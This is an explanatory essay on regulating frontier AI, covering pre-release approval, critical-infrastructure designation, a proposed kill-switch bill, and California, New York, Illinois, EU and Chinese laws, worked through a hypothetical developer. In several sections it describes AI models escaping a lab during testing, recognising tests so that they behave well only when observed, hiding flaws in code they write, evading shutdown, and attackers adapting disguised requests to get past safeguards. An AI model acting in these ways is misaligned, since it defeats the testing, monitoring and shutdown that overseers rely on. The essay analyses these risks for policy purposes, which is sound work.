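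*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for binding tests of frontier models before release. Amodei compares these models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the plan as FDA-style, although Amodei bases it mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An independent tester would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release if the risks were unacceptable.

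Amodei previously favoured transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what to test for, and a fixed list of tests might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to test for, and cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. His reasoning makes sense for hacking, where testers can see whether an attack works, but tests for loss of control are much less mature.

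### Objections to approval

Device approval depends on a product having a defined purpose. The FDA can ask whether an insulin app gives safe doses to adults with type 2 diabetes, but Dunmore 3 has no comparably defined purpose. Carpenter and Ezell warn that approval would suit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers applied it simplistically, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Amodei's plan avoids some of this difficulty by testing for four particular dangers instead of effectiveness, but it could miss other dangers.

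The 510(k) route would be an especially bad template for approving frontier models. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through it because they resemble an older device, but a new frontier model is most worrying where it can do something its predecessors could not. Lawmakers would need something closer to premarket approval.

Frequent updates are another problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative devices change when anyone alters the model, its instructions, its data sources or its guardrails. If each change needed approval, Dunmore might have to wait months to fix a jailbreak. A plan for pre-approved changes could let it strengthen filters immediately, while further training or access to new tools would need review. Such a plan could still miss new abilities, because users sometimes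 discover them in a model whose weights have not changed.

David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his argument that models would wait in long queues and that China would not adopt the same limits. Drug approval is discouragingly slow, and Amodei himself complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he wants to be faster. But much of that time is spent on human trials, which AI developers would mostly not need.

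The claim about China is weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that public-facing AI services there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. This shows that review before release is compatible with a fast-growing industry, but not that a thorough search for catastrophic abilities would be as quick, since the Chinese rules also aim to control content.

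Approval could also protect the companies that already lead the market. They can afford the tests and the lawyers, and they would probably help to design the tests. Approval can also shield a maker from some lawsuits, as the Supreme Court held in 2008 for class III devices. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Amodei's essay, would exempt most small developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. That addresses much of the objection, but a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape the rules.

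### What three million clean tests would prove

Even a regulator with plenty of time would struggle to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. When p is small, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no failures, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

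| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A single failure in the three million tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Dunmore could feasibly run that many short tests, because it can run thousands of copies of its model at once, but judging the answers is harder. If an expert needed five minutes for each one, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year. The FDA's discussion paper allows another language model to judge the answers if it is independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. But the judging model might overlook the same kinds of dangerous answer every time.

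Drug regulators don't rule out one-in-a-million harms before approval either. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction is still consistent with a rate of one in 1,000, so regulators keep watching for harm after sale. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Accepting more uncertainty may be reasonable for an app that sometimes gives poor advice, because the maker can correct the app after the first few reports, but it is much less reasonable when the first failure could kill thousands of people.

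The 3/n bound also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose one disguised request in ten million gets past Dunmore's safeguards. Three million random tests would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding one. But an attacker can adjust each attempt based on the last answer, and can reuse and share a disguise that works, so the safeguards may then fail on close to 100 percent of that attacker's requests.

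Combining safeguards reduces the number of tests needed if the safeguards fail independently. If the model's trained refusals and a separate filter each fail once in 1,000 times, both would then fail together once in a million times. Showing this would take about 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure, though with slightly less confidence. But the failures may not be independent, because a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

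Some models can tell when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as increasingly common. Suppose the successor to Dunmore 3 recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300,000 of the three million tests then provide evidence about what it does when it believes the situation is real, and the bound for those situations is one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no such evidence.

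Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real requests. The FDA paper suggests "shadow deployment", in which a device handles real cases but nobody acts on its output. This would work well for written answers but less well for a model that might break out of a network, because the testers would have to simulate the consequences of its actions, and the model might notice the simulation.

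Approval tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One repeatable failure can justify blocking a release, but considerable doubt remains even after millions of clean results. The best evidence for approval may be that skilled testers tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability and found that the model lacks it. But fewer models will be able to pass on that basis as they become more capable.

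### Permission before internal use

Medical device approval allows a company to market a product, so a similar rule for AI would not cover the unreleased model in the escape case. Two of Amodei's four dangers, loss of control and automated research, can cause harm inside a laboratory, but the power he proposes applies to release. Anthropic's framework adds a duty to secure the whole development environment but does not require permission to use a model there.

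The rules for investigational devices let makers test unapproved devices on people under certain conditions, because they often cannot collect clinical evidence any other way. If the study poses a significant risk, the maker needs approval from both the FDA and a review board that protects the participants. It submits its earlier test results, a study plan, a risk analysis and its monitoring arrangements. The study may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The maker must report unexpected serious harm within 10 working days and stop the study if the risk proves unreasonable. It may not sell the device as an ordinary product in the meantime.

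Lawmakers could adapt this to frontier models by requiring developers to submit evidence for outside review before a model's first serious internal use. Before giving the successor model real work or access to its code and the internet, Dunmore would have to submit its test results, a list of the systems the model could reach, a monitoring plan and the events that would make staff shut the model down. The reviewer would then see this evidence before the escape.

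Laboratories produce many versions of a model, so a separate 30-day wait for every internal version would slow research badly. One permission could instead cover a whole research programme within set limits, and the laboratory would apply again if a version showed a large jump in ability or needed wider access. The reviewers would also have to consider harm to outsiders, because the companies whose systems the escaped model damaged had never agreed to take part, unlike patients in a device study.

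Lawmakers would also need to depart from device law on laboratory work. The investigational rules apply when people take part in a study, so a company can test a prototype pacemaker on a bench without permission. But testing an AI model in a lab can cause an accident. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped during a test.

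## Models and their developers as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure law depends on how badly a country would suffer if a system stopped working, whereas medical device law depends on what a maker claims its product is for. A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Dunmore 3 could meet this definition if enough hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on it, whether or not the model itself was dangerous.

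### What designation does in the United States

The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health care and information technology, and the president can add another by memorandum. Each sector has a lead agency that studies its risks and coordinates with its companies. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, manages eight of the sectors. Companies in a designated sector can get often free government help, including security software, threat intelligence and support after an attack.

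Designation does not give the lead agency power to make a company secure its systems. That power comes from separate statutes, and these are much stronger in some sectors than in others. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid mandatory. An industry body writes the standards and a federal commission approves them. Before a utility lets someone work on its important control systems, it must check seven years of that person's criminal history. The utility must also check for new security patches at least every 35 days and report a serious compromise within an hour. The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. In 2019, one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

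Water is also a designated sector, but its lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, has much weaker powers over cybersecurity. In March 2023 it told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during regular inspections. Three states sued, an appeals court suspended the instruction, and the agency withdrew it that October. The information technology sector, where a model developer would most naturally belong, has no general security standards like those for electricity and relies mainly on cooperation.

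### The federal incident-reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies in all 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

These deadlines do not apply yet. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent it to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still waiting for approval on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

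Within the 16 sectors, CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most companies that are too big to count as small businesses, and some smaller ones. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives the estimated total as 316,244 organisations. As a large information technology company, Dunmore would probably be covered even if the president never created a sector for AI. But the final rule may be narrower. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the final rule's text is not public, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expected that CISA's June meetings with industry might lead to changes.

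Under the proposal, a company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality in its systems, which should include the theft of model weights. If it failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court, but could not fine the company. The reporting duty also includes no guidance on preventing further thefts.

The delay is partly due to the difficulty of deciding what companies should report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observes that "reportable incident" still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed the act. Utilities must already report some incidents to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Frontier AI laws with their own reporting duties add to this overlap.

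### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, binding duties follow much more directly from the category. The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, automatically covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. These organisations must manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

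A companion directive on critical entities deals with physical threats such as floods and sabotage. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers. Those organisations must assess their risks, take protective measures and report serious disruptions, and they can request background checks on people in sensitive jobs. Most of these duties do not apply to digital infrastructure, because NIS2 already requires data centres to protect themselves against physical threats.

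The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. As in the United States, the designation brought government help but no duties. The help consisted of a team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the government's cybersecurity experts and coordination with the emergency services. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill to add binding duties, including incident reporting.

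### A grid's software, a data centre and a developer

People who call AI critical infrastructure may mean software inside a power grid, the building where a model runs, or the company that trains the model, and the law treats each of these differently.

The electricity standards would apply to Dunmore's power company customer if it used the model to help control the grid. The power company would have to assess the security risks of buying from Dunmore and could demand better protection in the contract, but the regulator could not fine Dunmore. If the power company's staff only used the model to draft letters, the standards would mostly not apply.

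| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps run a power grid | Mandatory standards bind the grid operator | NIS2 binds the operator | Cybersecurity regulations bind the operator |
| Data centre that runs a model | Mainly voluntary cooperation | NIS2 binds the data centre's operator | Designated in 2024 |
| Model developer | Mainly voluntary cooperation | Not listed as such, though hosted access may count as a cloud service | Not designated as such, though hosted access may count as a cloud service |

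A secure data centre can also run an insecure model. Guards and backup generators do not stop a paying customer from manipulating the model, and the operator of a rented data centre may not know which model its machines are running.

### The case for designating developers

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to create a critical infrastructure sector for AI, led by CISA, that would include developers, their model weights, data centres and chip makers. Its strongest argument concerns theft by foreign states. Developers have a commercial reason to keep out ordinary criminals, but a private company cannot match a foreign intelligence service. The paper cites a RAND study that counted 38 distinct ways to steal a frontier model's weights. A government can warn a company about foreign hackers it is already watching,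 help investigate a break-in, and check job applicants against intelligence files that employers cannot see.

The group also argues that too many services depend on too few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many services at once. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into an official Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A lead agency could collect reports of such attacks, warn other companies and plan for how essential services would continue without a particular model.

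Designation alone would provide only some of these benefits, as the group acknowledges by asking Congress to have a task force audit data centres and develop enforceable security standards. The government may not need a new sector to provide the help. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme DHS launched in July.

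In 2024 the Biden administration refused a similar request to designate space systems, because they were already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation responds that AI has no comparable regulators and faces unusual threats, such as weight theft and poisoned training data. But much of its case is that AI is now part of finance, energy, defence and government, which is close to the administration's reason for refusing the space request. Hayden expects departments to fight over who would lead an AI sector. CISA has also been short of staff, and in September it was about to fill hundreds of vacancies (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

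### When keeping a model running is the danger

The case against designation is that it protects a useful service from outsiders, while a frontier model may itself be the threat. Critical infrastructure is defined by the harm that losing a system would cause, so the lead agency usually aims to keep the system running. If Dunmore discovered that Dunmore 3 had been hiding security flaws in the code it writes for customers, the safest response might be to switch the model off everywhere that night, but hospitals and the power company would immediately lose it. As a country depends more on a model, the case for designating it grows stronger, and so does the harm from switching it off.

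Officials could also use the critical infrastructure category to make a developer keep supplying a model against its judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, among the powers a lead agency could coordinate. The Pentagon's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude shows that this concern is realistic, although the threat did not rely on a critical infrastructure designation.

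A regulator can shut down critical infrastructure if a statute allows it. Nuclear power stations now belong to a designated critical infrastructure sector, and in March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five of them to shut down after engineers found an error in the calculations used to check whether their pipes could withstand an earthquake. Nuclear safety law gave the commission this power, and other power stations could replace much of the lost electricity. AI developers and their customers could similarly keep an older model ready to take over if a newer one is shut down. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could still use its other models.

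### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before Congress would give DHS an explicit shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office cites the breach and complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

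The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Their operators would come under the act if they offered the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS, acting through CISA, would have to:

- require these companies to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users and shut it down completely
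- require a report within 15 days of learning of a covered incident
- update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year
- consider, when it writes the shutdown rules, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to switch to a backup or an older version.

A covered incident occurs when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage also counts. Behaviour during "red-teaming or other structured testing" does not. If DHS decided, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown.

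The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the request to DHS would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The bill requires a finding that an incident has occurred and allows a court to review it, so Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, overstates the government's power when he warns that it could shut down AI "on a whim". But the definition of an incident is broad. Models often do something their operator did not intend, and an official could call a fairly minor case a loss of control. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the idea as bad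 policy inspired by science fiction. In practice, a switch on Dunmore's servers cannot stop a copy running somewhere else, and intruders who gained control of the switch could cut off every customer.

The bill may not have covered the two events its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer for DHS could reply that the test ended when the models escaped, and that one of them was already on sale. The bypass of Fable 5 would be harder to bring under the bill, because researchers had found a weakness but the model had not clearly caused a covered incident. Fable 5 was also only three days old at the time. If DHS applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in its first calendar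 year, when its developer knows least about how people will use it. DHS could correct this when it updates the definitions.

The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency power. DHS would struggle to stop a runaway model quickly if it learned of the problem only two weeks later.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Otherwise, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, so the group evidently thinks protecting AI as infrastructure is compatible with being able to switch it off. But if the group's proposal for an AI sector also succeeded, CISA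 would be responsible both for keeping the sector running and for ordering parts of it to stop.

### The four cases

Critical infrastructure law fits the theft of Dunmore 3's weights best, because it deals with foreign intruders and can require protection before a break-in. Standards like those for the electric grid would require Dunmore to vet its staff, limit access to the weights and monitor for intrusions. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, Dunmore would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours. The government could then warn other laboratories, but it could not make the thieves return every copy.

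Critical infrastructure rules fit the hosted attack poorly because the customer who makes the pathogen does not break into Dunmore's systems or interrupt its service, so there may be no cyber incident to report. The Kill Switch Act might allow DHS to shut the model down if officials treated its help as unintended behaviour that caused the deaths, but thousands of people would already have died.

In the publication case, Dunmore posts its own weights, so it loses nothing through an intrusion. When a group later uses a retrained copy to attack water systems, infrastructure law applies mainly to the water companies. They may have to report the attacks and repair the damage, but they had no say in whether Dunmore published the model.

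The escape shows an advantage of infrastructure law over product and device law, which is that its duties can depend on who operates a system, even if nobody has sold it. NIS2, for example, covers the networks an organisation uses for its own work as well as those that serve customers. A similar American standard could cover the successor model while it was still inside Dunmore's laboratory. Security standards mostly aim to keep intruders out, but some of the measures they use, such as separate networks, limits on outgoing connections and careful logging, would also make a model's escape harder to carry out and easier to notice. Such standards would not require Dunmore to find out whether the model was likely to try to escape. The Kill Switch Act as written would not fill that gap, because Dunmore had not offered the successor to anyone outside the company.

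## Laws that make frontier models a category of their own

A legislature can write a statute specifically for frontier models, with a trigger that suits them, instead of treating them as munitions or medical devices. California, New York and Illinois have done so, and the European Union has done something similar in one chapter of its AI Act. In most of these laws, the first test for coverage is the amount of computation used to train the model. A developer knows roughly how much that will be before it has a customer or even a finished model, so the duties can start earlier than they do under product or device law.

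### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains such a model or starts to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

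The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The hosted attack on Dunmore 3 fits the first description, and the escape fits the third. But the definition probably would not cover an attack on a water system in which a human hacker directed the model step by step, however many people died, because a person was supervising the model and its help did not concern one of the listed weapons.

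A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum for any of these. Because California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise Dunmore to promise as little as possible. Publication discourages this to some extent, since customers and critics can compare companies' frameworks, and the developer must publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

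When Dunmore releases a new model, it must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses, summarises Dunmore's assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outsiders were involved in them. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published.

SB 53 covers internal use more directly than the older categories do. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In the escape case, Dunmore would have had to consider the danger of its successor model before the model got out. But if it had concluded that the danger was low, the office could only have read and filed the summary.

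The rules on incidents are weaker. Developers must report theft of weights or loss of control only if it results in death, bodily injury or other harm large enough to count as a catastrophe. Dunmore would not have to tell California that the weights of Dunmore 3 had been stolen if nobody had yet come to harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These conditions help explain how a state official could conclude in August that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

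The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. This protection may be one of the law's more useful parts, because officials have few other ways to learn that a company's own experts disagree with its reassuring summary.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. If a well-funded laboratory with no sales trained the most capable model in the world, it would have to provide California with a basic release report and incident reports, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

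### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was considerably tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it.

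The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the law now uses the same $500 million revenue test and that the maximum penalties have fallen to $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred. It also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could add detail later without a new statute. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

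Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses the same basic design but adds an audit requirement that neither of the other states has. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

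An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor uses. Dunmore's auditor would largely check the company against its own framework, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote. Dunmore's auditor could usefully discover that the company had skipped a biology test it had promised to run, but could not object that it should have promised a harder one.

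### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and stronger duties. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

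Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. California mostly asks Dunmore to describe its approach to such matters, while the EU requires it to reduce the risk, although the statute leaves open how much reduction is enough.

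A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, and following it is one way to show compliance. Developers that sign the code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Dunmore's turnover were €20 billion, it could owe €600 million for a breach that might cost it $1 million in California. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most of these duties and powers depend on the model reaching the EU market, and it is still uncertain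 how far the act covers internal use.

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size. They cover a small public chatbot, for example, but not a very large model that only its developer's staff use. Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and filing before launch.

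The assessment also has a different aim. Providers use a national standard under which they prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers sample 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass, which may be workable for political or commercial content but would be reckless for pathogens.

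| Law | Trigger | Who owes the main duties | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
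| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers that put the model on the EU market | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public | The service's provider | Promptly, for illegal content | Fines or suspension under several laws | August 2023 |

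### Which side of the line a model falls on

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those.

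Suppose Dunmore 3 has 400 billion parameters and Dunmore first trained it on 30 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold but below California's. Dunmore then used another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that worked. SB 53 counts later training by the developer, so the total of 1.12 × 10^26 makes Dunmore 3 a frontier model in California too.

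Dunmore next uses distillation to make a smaller model, the student. It has 50 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, including two trillion generated by Dunmore 3. Dunmore 3 uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, so generating the two trillion adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations to the 6 × 10^24 needed to train the student.

| Model | Operations | EU threshold of 10^25 | US states' threshold of 10^26 |
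|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore 3 after initial training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Dunmore 3 after reinforcement learning | 1.12 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| The distilled student | 7.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The student might match Dunmore 3 in the subjects that the answers covered, perhaps including dangerous ones, with less than a tenth of the computation. The AI Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the student stays below the EU's threshold even with that added. Neither law clearly includes the computation used to train the teacher. A regulator in California could argue that the student is a "material modification" of Dunmore 3, but the argument would be weak because Dunmore trained a new set of weights.

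Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because much of its computation goes into producing attempts rather than adjusting the weights. If Dunmore counted only the adjustments, and these made up a quarter of the work, its total would fall to 8.2 × 10^25 and Dunmore 3 would no longer be a frontier model in California. The statute's wording favours counting all of it, because it includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, but an outsider would need Dunmore's internal records to check what it had counted. A model can also do better on hard problems by spending longer on each answer, and none of that computation is training.

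Fixed thresholds also become outdated as technology improves. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would be matched in three years by an equally capable model that takes 1.25 × 10^25, and in four years by one that falls below the EU's threshold as well. Cheaper chips would push more ordinary models above the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

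The best argument for classifying models by the computation used to train them is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists, and by then it may already be dangerous. A computation threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must run tests, as long as the tests measure abilities, but it is a poor way to judge which models are safe. The EU combines a threshold with a power to designate smaller models, which is better than a threshold alone, provided the Commission notices those models in time.

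### A federal test of abilities, and a new name

The federal government chose to measure an ability directly. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Such a test could catch the distilled model that the state laws miss, if that model were good at hacking, but it would overlook a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking.

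A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary. The order says explicitly that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This made the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic ten days later even more surprising. By early August the White House was inviting companies to review a safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

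On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that the new term covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, and that current statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order gives Dunmore no new duty, but it asks the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted one, it could determine which models future federal laws cover. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. A definition that simply renamed all AI would cover spam filters as well as Dunmore 3, so it would be useless for deciding which models should have catastrophic-risk duties.

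### The September accord

The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start".

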